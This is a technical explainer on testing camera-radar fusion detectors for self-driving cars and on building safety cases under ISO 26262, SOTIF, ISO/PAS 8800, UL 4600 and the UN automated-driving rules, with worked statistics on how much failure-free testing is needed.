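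These results can mean that fusion tolerates bad radar data, or that radar contributes too little to make up for a failed camera. The study's explanation supports both readings. Detectors of this kind commonly propose objects from the camera image, then keep only the radar points that fit a proposal. This discards many false radar points, but also real echoes from obstacles that the camera missed.

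Deleting points at random is also a mild test for a single obstacle. If an obstacle returns four radar points and the test deletes 70% of all points, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the four remains. An attacker trying to hide the obstacle would delete all four. The study did not test hiding a chosen object, and it never disturbed both sensors at once.

### Switching a sensor off completely

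The original CRN paper runs a more severe test, switching off all the cameras or all the radars and measuring the score for cars on a scale from 0 to 100. It runs the same test on BEVFusion, another camera-radar network, and compares both with detectors built for a single sensor.

| Detector | Both sensors | Radar off | Cameras off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | 68.8 | 43.8 | 12.8 |
| BEVFusion | 63.9 | 34.4 | 14.3 |
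| Camera-only detector | – | 49.4 | – |
| Radar-only detector | – | – | 30.6 |

CRN loses more than a third of its score without radar, so radar contributes a lot when it works. Without radar, CRN also scores lower than the camera-only detector. Radar mainly seems to help the network locate cars that the cameras have found, because with the cameras off, CRN scores less than half as much as the simple radar-only detector. A separate radar detector running alongside CRN would therefore be a better backup for the cameras than CRN's own radar input.

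Training can reduce this dependence. *CramNet* (2022) describes sensor dropout, which blanks out either the camera or the radar features in 20% of training steps, but never both, so the network is also trained to detect objects with one sensor. CRN's training also included randomly missing data, but its scores still fell steeply, so a developer who uses such a method needs to show how well it worked.

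Distance matters as much as the choice of sensor. The CRN paper also gives scores for cars in three distance bands.

| Detector | 0–30 m | 30–60 m | 60–100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 65.4 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| Radar only | 36.6 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Lidar only | 84.3 | 35.8 | 4.8 |
| CRN | 82.6 | 42.6 | 7.0 |

A car at 108 km/h needs 90 m to stop. At that distance, none of these detectors could make up for another's misses, although each performs far better within 30 m. Production sensors and networks may work at longer range, but a developer has to show that the backup works at the stopping distance, not just near the car.

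### Noise and bad weather in both sensors

Yue, Lin and colleagues (*RobuRCDet*, ICLR 2025) tried to make camera-radar detection more robust when both sensors give poor data. They simulated four kinds of radar error on nuScenes: missing points, false points, shifted points, and wrong values for speed or echo strength. They also added rain, snow, fog and darkness to the camera images.

The network spreads each radar point into the cells around it, so that groups of points reinforce each other and isolated ones weaken. It also estimates how reliable the camera image is and gives the radar more weight when that estimate is low.

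| Condition | Network without the two methods | With both methods |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 42.4 | 45.5 |
| Simulated errors in both sensors | 23.9 | 30.1 |

The gain of about 6 points is useful, but the improved network still lost a third of its score when both sensors were poor. On real night recordings, it averaged 28.2 across all classes, compared with 25.2 for CRN. For cars alone, the scores were nearly equal, at 73.4 and 73.0. Both networks must therefore have scored poorly on the other classes, although some of those classes may be rare in the night recordings.

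Each method could also cause a miss. A distant pedestrian may return only one or two radar points, which look much like isolated noise. The camera network can also fail to recognise an unusual object in a clear image. The camera's reliability estimate would then be high, and the network would reduce the weight of the radar even though the camera had missed the object. Tests in fog and darkness would not expose this weakness, so testers should also use unusual obstacles in bright daylight.

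### One kind of object against three sensors

An attacker can deliberately create a common cause of sensor failure. Zhu and Miao's team, which had earlier hidden cars from a radar network in the TileMask experiment, looked for a passive object that would affect camera, lidar and radar together. They drove a test car towards a parked saloon, from 30 m away to 5 m away, in two places, with and without two small objects of this kind.

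| Sensor | Frames with the car detected, without the objects | With the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| Any of the three | – | 10% |

The test used the most lenient late-fusion rule, in which a detection by any one sensor counts, but the car went undetected in 90% of 351 frames. The sensors' ordinary miss rates would not have predicted this. Lidar ordinarily missed the car in 3% of frames and the camera in 1%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss it in about 1 in 3,300 frames. The radar missed it in none of the 343 frames without the objects.

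No sensor detected the parked car beyond 15 m. The combined recall was 5% between 10 and 15 m and 24% between 5 and 10 m. The test car drove at up to 20 mph (32 km/h) and needs 11 m to stop from that speed. When Zhu and colleagues fed the detections into Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, its planning software stopped the vehicle 8 m short of the parked car when the objects were absent, but the vehicle hit the parked car when they were present.

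The experiment covered two places, one main target and short distances, and the attackers knew the whole fusion system in advance. The radar used conventional processing with CFAR, so the result does not show how a learned radar network would respond. In simulation on another public dataset, retraining the system raised its recall under attack from 6% to 50%, still leaving half the frames without a detection.

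Few other experiments have tried anything similar. In *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found only a small number that targeted sensor fusion, and little testing in real conditions. They warn that attackers can also target the rules a car uses to reconcile conflicting sensor readings.

### Cameras alone or independent chains

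Companies disagree about whether a car should have radar at all, and Tesla has held both positions. In 2016 it announced that radar would become the primary sensor of its Autopilot system, according to Fortune (2016), and its chief executive, Elon Musk, praised radar for working through rain, snow, fog and dust. In May 2021 the company began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar in North America. The Model S and Model X followed in 2022, according to Electrek (2025), which also reports that Tesla engineers had tried to persuade Musk to keep radar.

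Musk argues that a second sensor can make a good first one worse. According to Teslarati, he said that the cameras had become so good that radar was lowering the signal-to-noise ratio. In 2025 he extended the argument to lidar: "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", meaning conflicts between what the sensors report. The argument has some support from drivers' complaints, described in Claims Journal (2021), that their Teslas had braked abruptly under bridges and overpasses, a known weakness of older radars. Cost is another reason to leave out the extra sensors. Contrary Research, an investor's research site, notes that Tesla wants to build its driverless Cybercab for $30,000 and avoid the detailed maps that Waymo makes of each city.

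Removing radar ends its conflicts with the cameras, but the camera errors that caused some of those conflicts remain. If the camera network misses a stopped lorry, a camera-only car has no other sensor to detect it. Cameras also cause false braking, as in the Hyundai recall.

IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported in 2021 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras, radar and lidar. The supplier Mobileye argues for keeping the sensors separate as well as having several. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one chain that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each chain is designed to detect everything around the car and build a complete model of it. Mobileye ran a separate development fleet for each chain to check that each can drive alone. In the finished car, the camera chain is the main system and the radar and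 lidar chain is the backup.

Mobileye says that if one chain fails, the car can keep driving safely on the other, whereas a car that fuses raw data has to stop at once. It also says that testing each chain takes only tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a fused system.

The second claim depends on how often both chains fail at the same time. If each chain fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If 5% of the failures share a cause, both fail together about once in 200,000 hours, which is 500 times as often. Separating the chains removes some shared causes, since neither network depends on the other's data. But fog still affects the cameras in one chain and the lidar in the other, and both chains may lack training examples of the same unusual objects.

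Tesla and Mobileye both have products to sell, and none of these statements gives a rate of missed obstacles. Separate sensing chains are easier to assess because a tester can count each chain's misses and compare them. To support the camera-only position, a developer would have to show that cameras alone miss no more obstacles than cameras and radar together on the same approaches, including those in fog and darkness.

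### Switching off and corrupting each sensor in turn

Before introducing any disturbances, testers should record what each sensor detects on its own over many approaches to obstacles. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 approaches, the radar fails to detect 50 obstacles in time, the camera fails to detect 40, and both fail to detect 8.

| | Camera confirms in time | Camera misses |
|---|---|---|
| Radar confirms in time | 9,918 | 32 |
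| Radar misses | 42 | 8 |

If the radar and camera failed independently, both would miss the same obstacle about 0.2 times in 10,000 approaches. They did so 8 times, which indicates a strong shared cause. The most useful figure is the camera's miss rate on the obstacles that the radar missed. The camera missed 8 of those 50 obstacles, or 16%, compared with 0.4% overall. Because there were only 50 radar misses, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 7% to 29%. Testers can narrow it by staging more of the situations in which the radar tends to miss obstacles, such as a pedestrian beside a parked car.

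The next step is to repeat the approaches with one sensor disturbed at a time. Engineers can do most of this by altering recordings, then confirm the worst cases on a test track.

| Disturbance | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Radar off | whether the camera and lidar can replace it |
| Only the obstacle's echo removed from the raw radar data | whether an apparently clear radar picture overrules the camera |
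| Front camera off, then blurred | whether radar or lidar can trigger braking without it |
| Lidar off, then thinned as in fog | whether the other two sensors are enough |
| Camera and lidar degraded together | whether radar can support the car in fog |
| One sensor delayed by 0.25 s or turned by 1 degree | whether the software notices the mismatch |

A system that passes a test with the radar switched off could still fail one that removes a single echo. Switching the radar off can trigger a fault warning, and the software can then rely on the other sensors. But a radar that misses a pedestrian still sends normal data, which show an empty lane.

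Testers should report recall by distance and encounter misses for the obstacle ahead, and compare both with the results of a detector built for the remaining sensors alone. If the fused system does worse, as CRN did, the developer should consider running that separate detector as a backup. As with simulated radar faults, the results measure how sensitive the system is but don't predict how often it will fail.

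### What the car should do when sensors disagree

The software first has to measure the disagreement. The October 2026 study suggests dividing the difference between two distance estimates by their combined uncertainty:

e = |d₁ − d₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂)

If the camera puts an object at 60 m with an uncertainty of 6 m and the radar puts it at 40 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, e is the 20 m difference divided by the combined uncertainty of 6.5 m, or about 3. At a value this large, at least one estimate is probably wrong, but e does not show which one. The study suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and checking which sensor's estimate differs from the prediction. It did not test this idea, and the prediction cannot help with an obstacle that one of the sensors has never detected.

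When the sensors disagree, the car can brake gently while it gathers more data. Suppose it is travelling at 108 km/h when the radar reports a stationary object 150 m ahead and the camera reports a clear lane. If the car holds its speed for two seconds, it will be 90 m from the object, exactly its stopping distance on a dry road. If it instead slows at 2 m/s², it will be 94 m away and travelling at 94 km/h, from which it can stop in 69 m, leaving a margin of 25 m. This braking is below the 0.25 g limit in the American false-braking tests, but a car that slowed like this for every bridge would still annoy its passengers and the drivers behind.

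If the object is still there after two seconds, the car should brake harder even if the camera still shows a clear lane, unless the radar's height measurement shows that the object is a bridge or sign. This rule reduces misses but causes some false braking, so testers should measure both with the same software.

When a sensor has failed or its data are clearly unreliable, the car should drive no faster than the remaining sensors allow. If the radar is off and the cameras can confirm a pedestrian only within 50 m, the stopping-distance formula gives a limit of 78 km/h on a dry road and 57 km/h on a slippery one. If no remaining sensor can detect obstacles reliably, an automated car should stop in a safe place. In a car with a human driver, the system should warn the driver early and keep slowing down until the driver takes over.

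## Building the safety case under the vehicle standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers combine miss counts, fault tests and speed limits to make this argument. Several standards shape it, each covering a different reason a radar network might miss an obstacle.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of these standards, including one written jointly with SAE International, an engineering society. UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards body, publishes UL 4600. UNECE publishes UN Regulation No. 155 and the UN braking rules.

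| Standard or rule | Question it covers | Example for a radar network | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if a part breaks? | a memory error changes the network's weights | second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | What if nothing breaks but the car still misses the obstacle? | a parked car's echo masks a pedestrian | first, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Are the learned component and its data sound? | the training recordings contain few stopped cars | first, 2024 |
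| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | What if someone attacks? | a transmitter hides a stopped car | both 2021 |
| UL 4600 | Is the whole argument complete? | nobody considered bumper repairs | third, 2023 |

A safety case should state which edition of each standard it follows, because ISO is revising them. In March 2026 the vocabulary part of ISO 26262 was still a working draft, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*. The British engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2025) expected the third edition at the end of 2027, while the consultancy Omnex (2026) now expects it in the second quarter of 2028. Omnex lists the validation of machine learning among the gaps the committee still has to fill. It also expects a formal draft of the next ISO 21448 at the end of 2028 and a new ISO/SAE 21434 in 2029.

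### ASIL ratings and hardware failures

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by electronics that malfunction because of a broken part or a design error. The team lists the malfunctions using the failure-analysis methods described earlier, then gives each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A (least strict) to D (strictest).

The level depends on three scores. Severity runs from 1 to 3. Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from 1 to 3, with 3 for hazards that people can hardly avoid. The standard sets out the levels in a table, but adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

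These ratings are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each score.

| Malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance system fails to brake for a pedestrian | 3 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian | 3 | 3 | 3 | C |
| Car brakes hard for nothing in dense traffic | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |

In a car with a driver, these scores give false braking a stricter rating than a missed pedestrian, because the team assumes that the driver will brake for the pedestrian. The two BlueCruise crashes show that this assumption can fail.

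A higher ASIL means stricter development methods and, for hardware, a lower permitted rate of dangerous random failures. The usual target for ASIL D is fewer than one such failure per 100 million hours of operation. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 500 hours a year, that allows one failure every two years.

Suppose that each car meets a stopped obstacle in its lane once every 100 hours, and that the network misses 1 in 10,000 of them. The fleet meets 500,000 obstacles a year and misses 50, a hundred times the number of hardware failures. The hardware works correctly in all 50 cases. Its failure rate would stay the same if the developer installed a network that missed every pedestrian, so the radar chip's ASIL D rating is no evidence that the network has a low miss rate. HORIBA MIRA warns that people use the term ASIL too readily without proper context.

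### Sorting scenarios under SOTIF

When a radar misses an obstacle without malfunctioning, the miss falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, for example if nobody required the system to respond to cars that had already stopped. It can also lie in performance, for example if the radar cannot separate a pedestrian from a parked car until the vehicle is too close to stop.

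American regulators have begun to use the same vocabulary. In July 2026, NHTSA told driverless-car developers that their vehicles' failures around emergency crews were a "functional insufficiency", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

SOTIF sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | a stopped car on an empty, dry road at a speed the team has tested | a pedestrian whose echo CFAR discards beside a parked car |
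| Unknown | an unusual trailer that nobody tested but the network detects | a type of road sign that hides cars stopped beneath it, before anyone has noticed the problem |

Engineers aim to make both unsafe groups small enough to accept. For a known problem, they look for the triggering condition, the circumstance on the road that exposes the shortfall, and then change the system or restrict its use. For the masked pedestrian, they could fit a radar with finer angular resolution, change how CFAR averages neighbouring cells, or lower the car's speed beside parked vehicles. They test the scenario again after the change, since a new CFAR rule may cause false alarms elsewhere.

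Unknown problems are harder because nobody can write a test for them. Engineers have to drive in varied conditions, look for surprises and estimate how many remain. The Good–Turing formula can help by using the number of causes seen only once to estimate the chance that the next miss has a new cause. If engineers trace 40 misses in road tests to their causes, and six of those causes account for one miss each, that chance is about 6/40, or 15%.

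That estimate holds only if the next drives resemble the earlier ones. If all 40 misses came from German towns, it does not show how many new causes of misses would appear on Korean motorways in snow.

### The learned component and its data

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to parts of a vehicle that use AI, with a focus on machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A 2024 ISO draft includes clauses on data and on designing metrics and thresholds.

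The argument about data for a radar detector has to show that the recordings contain enough examples of the obstacles and conditions the safety claim covers, that the labels are correct, and that no test recording influenced training. K-Radar would be poor evidence for a claim about pedestrians because it has too few examples of them and its official split puts frames from the same drives in both the training and test sets.

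In the argument about the network, the team should explain how it chose the confidence threshold. If engineers raised the threshold after complaints of false braking, every miss rate they measured at the old value is out of date.

### Attacks and gaps between the standards

ISO/SAE 21434, not ISO 21448, covers cybersecurity threats. It requires engineers to list the ways an attacker could cause harm, rate how feasible and damaging each one is, and decide what to do about it. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, the law also requires a manufacturer to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity, and the approval authority checks each type of vehicle.

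The SOTIF and cybersecurity teams could both leave out some radar attacks. In the TileMask experiment, small objects placed on a parked car hid it from the network. The SOTIF team may exclude such an attack because it is deliberate, and the cybersecurity team may exclude it because the attacker never touches the approaching car or sends it a signal. The safety case should name the team responsible for attacks that use passive objects.

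UL 4600 is useful for finding such gaps because it covers the whole safety argument. It contains long lists of topics that a developer must address or justify leaving out, including maintenance, sensor damage and changes after release. It also requires an assessment by someone independent of the development team. It does not set a permitted miss rate.

A safety case can cover every topic and still rest on weak evidence. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), an SAE paper, therefore evaluates how well the evidence supports each claim before assessing the case as a whole.

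### How many clean encounters are enough

The evidence for a low miss rate has to come from a large number of separate encounters with obstacles. If the true miss rate is p and encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 3,000 encounters, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss, and more if any misses occur.

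| Misses in the test | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Encounters needed to show fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,051,000 |

A good system can fail a test plan that permits no misses. If the true miss rate is 1 in a million, ten times better than claimed, the system has a 26% chance of missing at least once in 300,000 encounters. Under a plan with 474,000 encounters and one permitted miss, the same system would pass 92% of the time.

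The team has to set the test plan before testing starts. Suppose it plans to stop at 300,000 encounters but decides after a single miss to continue to 474,000. A system whose true miss rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and repeated extensions would raise that chance further.

Collecting this much data on the road is slow. If a car meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 1,000 km, recording 300,000 encounters takes 300 million km of driving. A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would need 30 years. Developers can try to justify collecting less data by arguing that a camera will detect what the radar misses, but this argument helps only to a limited extent because a common cause can make both sensors fail together.

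### Frames, chosen scenarios and software updates

Counting frames instead of approaches overstates the size of a test. At 20 frames per second, an approach that lasts three seconds produces 60 frames, so 300,000 frames without a miss may come from only 5,000 approaches. The upper bound on the miss rate per approach is then about 1 in 1,700.

Approaches to the same place also resemble one another. For m approaches at each site and a correlation ρ between their results, a common approximation for the effective number is

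n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test consists of 1,000 encounters at each of 300 sites, and the correlation ρ between outcomes at the same site is 0.1, the 300,000 encounters provide about as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones. Nobody can measure ρ from a test with no missed detections, so it is safer to use many sites with few repeats at each.

The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Suppose 3,000 of the 300,000 encounters without a miss took place in rain. The upper bound on the miss rate in rain is then 1 in 1,000. If 10% of customers' encounters happen in rain, misses in rain could contribute 1 in 10,000 to the overall miss rate, which is ten times the claimed rate. The developer needs either more encounters in rain or a claim restricted to dry weather.

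Testing mostly difficult scenarios is a good way to find faults, but the resulting miss rate does not apply to ordinary driving unless the team weights each scenario by how often it occurs.

Each software update requires new evidence, because the earlier failure-free encounters tested the old version. If the 100 test cars above received a new network each month, each version would meet about 830 stopped vehicles. Even with no failures, that would support an upper bound of only 1 in 280 on the failure rate.

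If the developer saved raw radar samples, it can run the new network on the recorded encounters. This gives good evidence of whether the update has made the detector worse on those recordings, but weaker evidence of a low miss rate, since the developer may have tuned the new version on the same data. A replay also cannot show what the radar would have received if the car had braked earlier and followed a different path.

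### An example argument

This invented argument covers a single claim about stopped cars in rain. A car travelling at 80 km/h needs 93 m to stop on a slippery road.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 80 km/h, in rain of up to 16 mm/h averaged over a minute, the radar confirms a stopped car in its lane at least 93 m away in all but 1 in 1,000 approaches |
| Evidence | signal calculations, and 3,000 approaches in rain on roads absent from the training data, all with confirmation in time |
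| Assumptions | a clean sensor cover, braking of at least 3 m/s², no software changes, and test encounters like those customers will meet |
| Strongest objection | most of the 3,000 cars stood at the end of a queue |
| Monitoring result that would overturn the claim | six or more late or missing confirmations in the first 2,000 approaches in rain after release |

The signal calculation uses the example radar, which reaches its target performance on a typical car at 175 m. By the fourth-power law, the echo at 93 m is 11 dB stronger than at 175 m, and the rain weakens it by only about 1.5 dB. The radar should therefore receive a usable echo, and the main doubt is whether the network will recognise it.

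This makes the objection about queues serious. The radar has often seen the last car in a queue moving, and there are other cars around it. A car that has broken down alone may have been stationary since it first came into view. Above its speed threshold, Ford's cruise control ignored such cars. If only 300 of the 3,000 approaches were to lone cars, the evidence supports a miss rate of 1 in 100 for them.

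The developer could record 2,700 more approaches to lone cars, or restrict the claim and slow the vehicle in rain. At 50 km/h, the stopping distance on the same road is 39 m, and the echo from a car at that distance is 15 dB stronger than at 93 m. The developer would still need evidence for the lower speed, but the same 300 recordings may show that the network detects every lone car from well beyond 39 m.

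### Monitoring after release

A monitoring threshold should allow for chance. If the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, a fleet would average two failures in 2,000 approaches, and six or more would occur only 1.7% of the time. Six failures are therefore strong evidence that the rate is higher than claimed. A serious crash should prompt an immediate investigation, even if it is the only failure.

The developer can find many late radar confirmations automatically in fleet data. If the radar first confirms a stopped car at 40 m, that car was normally in view at 93 m too, unless another vehicle blocked it. If the radar misses an obstacle completely, there is no confirmation to search for, so the developer has to look for cases where the camera detected an obstacle, the driver braked hard or the vehicle hit something.

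Regulators are also studying warning signs that appear before a crash. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of such signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Signs were scored on how well they separated crashes from normal driving, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision at current speeds scored 0.832.

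Both indicators require the distance to the obstacle. If the radar supplies that distance and misses the obstacle, neither indicator can be calculated when the danger is greatest. A radar's safety indicators should therefore use distances from another sensor or from a later reconstruction of the scene.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. Its radar detects objects on a collision course, and a YOLO image-detection network determines from the camera image whether they are pedestrians.

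The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. AMLAS begins by defining the scope of the argument, then covers requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Together these stages produce 34 pieces of documentation. Verification requires data that have not influenced training in any way.

Borg and colleagues chose a very narrow set of driving conditions, and their safety case was still large. They claim the evidence for the learned component is sufficient within those conditions.

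The team also reported three practical difficulties. Simulated images were a particularly poor source of negative examples, meaning objects that are not pedestrians, so the false-alarm results may not carry over to a real road. Evaluating object detectors was unintuitive enough that the team needed training. The formula for choosing the best network included a safety decision that the whole team had to agree on.

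The formula's weighting of misses and false alarms can change which network is chosen. In a hypothetical example, network A misses 2% of pedestrians and gives false alarms in 1% of cases, while network B misses 4% and gives false alarms in 0.1%. If the formula adds the two error rates with equal weight, A has the lower (better) score, 3 against 4.1. If it counts each false alarm five times, B has the lower score, 4.5 against 7, although it misses twice as many pedestrians.

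For a learned radar, SMIRK is more useful as a model of how to organise the argument than as evidence. Its learned component processes camera images only for objects the radar selects, so it cannot correct a radar miss. A team with a learned radar would have to start its argument with the radar's miss rate and support that figure with real recordings.

SMIRK's safety case also excludes attacks, because SOTIF does not cover them. Borg and colleagues tested the complete braking system as well as the network, an approach worth copying. They cite earlier work showing that tests of a network alone miss many safety violations.

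### What is law and who checks

The ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A developer can assess its own work or hire an outside assessor. As of December 2026, legal requirements vary by country.

| Rule | Status | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity | law in the EU and other countries that apply it | the approval authority, before sale |
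| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | not yet in force | the approval authority, once it applies |
| EU rules on fully automated vehicles | law | the approval authority |
| China's standard GB 44721:2026 | mandatory for new types from July 2027 | Chinese authorities |
| US federal safety standards | law, but with no standard for automated driving performance | the manufacturer certifies, and NHTSA can investigate |

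A UN forum adopted the text of Regulation 185 on 24 June 2026, together with a parallel global technical regulation for countries that do not use the UN approval system. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But the formal treaty notice (United Nations, 2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

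According to Connected Automated Driving, the regulation requires a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system and submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations and tests are credible, monitor vehicles in use and record safety data. The driving system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the regulation relies more on this evidence than on tests with fixed pass marks.

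Governments are still working out how to apply the vehicle standards. A British paper from September 2026 found some requirements with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Japan has proposed looking at whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own rules, since investigators may be unable to find out why such a model failed. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage AI, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. A company's own tests of its radar network after each update would then matter more.

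Under a separate British proposal, an automated driving system could be approved apart from the vehicle. This could spare a supplier from repeating the assessment for every car model, but the paper warns that suppliers might withhold information. The vehicle manufacturer would still need data on the obstacles the radar missed, and the radar would need new tests behind each model's bumper.

The EU's existing rules for approving fully automated vehicles require the manufacturer's documents to demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its life, according to the text on EUR-Lex. China published its own mandatory standard in July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of vehicle with these systems from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

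The United States voted for the UN rules but has no equivalent federal standard in force. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. Any resulting standard must contain objective tests, so it may differ considerably from the UN approach. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance from 2017, and the new version may include a chapter on safety cases.

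For now, NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are on the road. Companies must report certain crashes, and between June and December 2025 they reported 517 involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. NHTSA says its follow-up with companies contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. Crash reports are a poor measure of radar misses because they leave out misses that a driver or another sensor corrected.

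Congress has not created a federal framework for driverless cars. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the House transport bill leaves out the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would create one. The bill does include a manufacturer-led safety-case requirement for automated trucks. States such as California run their own permit systems.

### Process and performance

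A company can follow every step of a standard and still produce a radar that misses stopped cars, so critics object that the standards certify a process rather than a result. HORIBA MIRA's description of ISO 26262 supports this objection. The company calls the standard a process framework that specifies what to do but not necessarily how, and reports a "tick box" mentality among users.

Tests alone cannot prove a very low miss rate either. The 300,000 encounters in the earlier example would take 30 years to collect, and the result would be worthless if the team had counted frames instead of encounters, tested on training roads or changed the software halfway through. An audit of the process can reveal these errors, which the final miss rate would not show. Monitoring can then correct a claim that proves too optimistic.

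This reply is convincing only when the safety case contains a measured miss rate that an outsider can check, and a certificate for good development practice can't replace that measurement. The UN regulation's comparison with a human driver doesn't determine an acceptable miss rate, because GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to make the comparison and doesn't presume that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore both submit acceptable safety cases while their radars miss stopped cars at very different rates.
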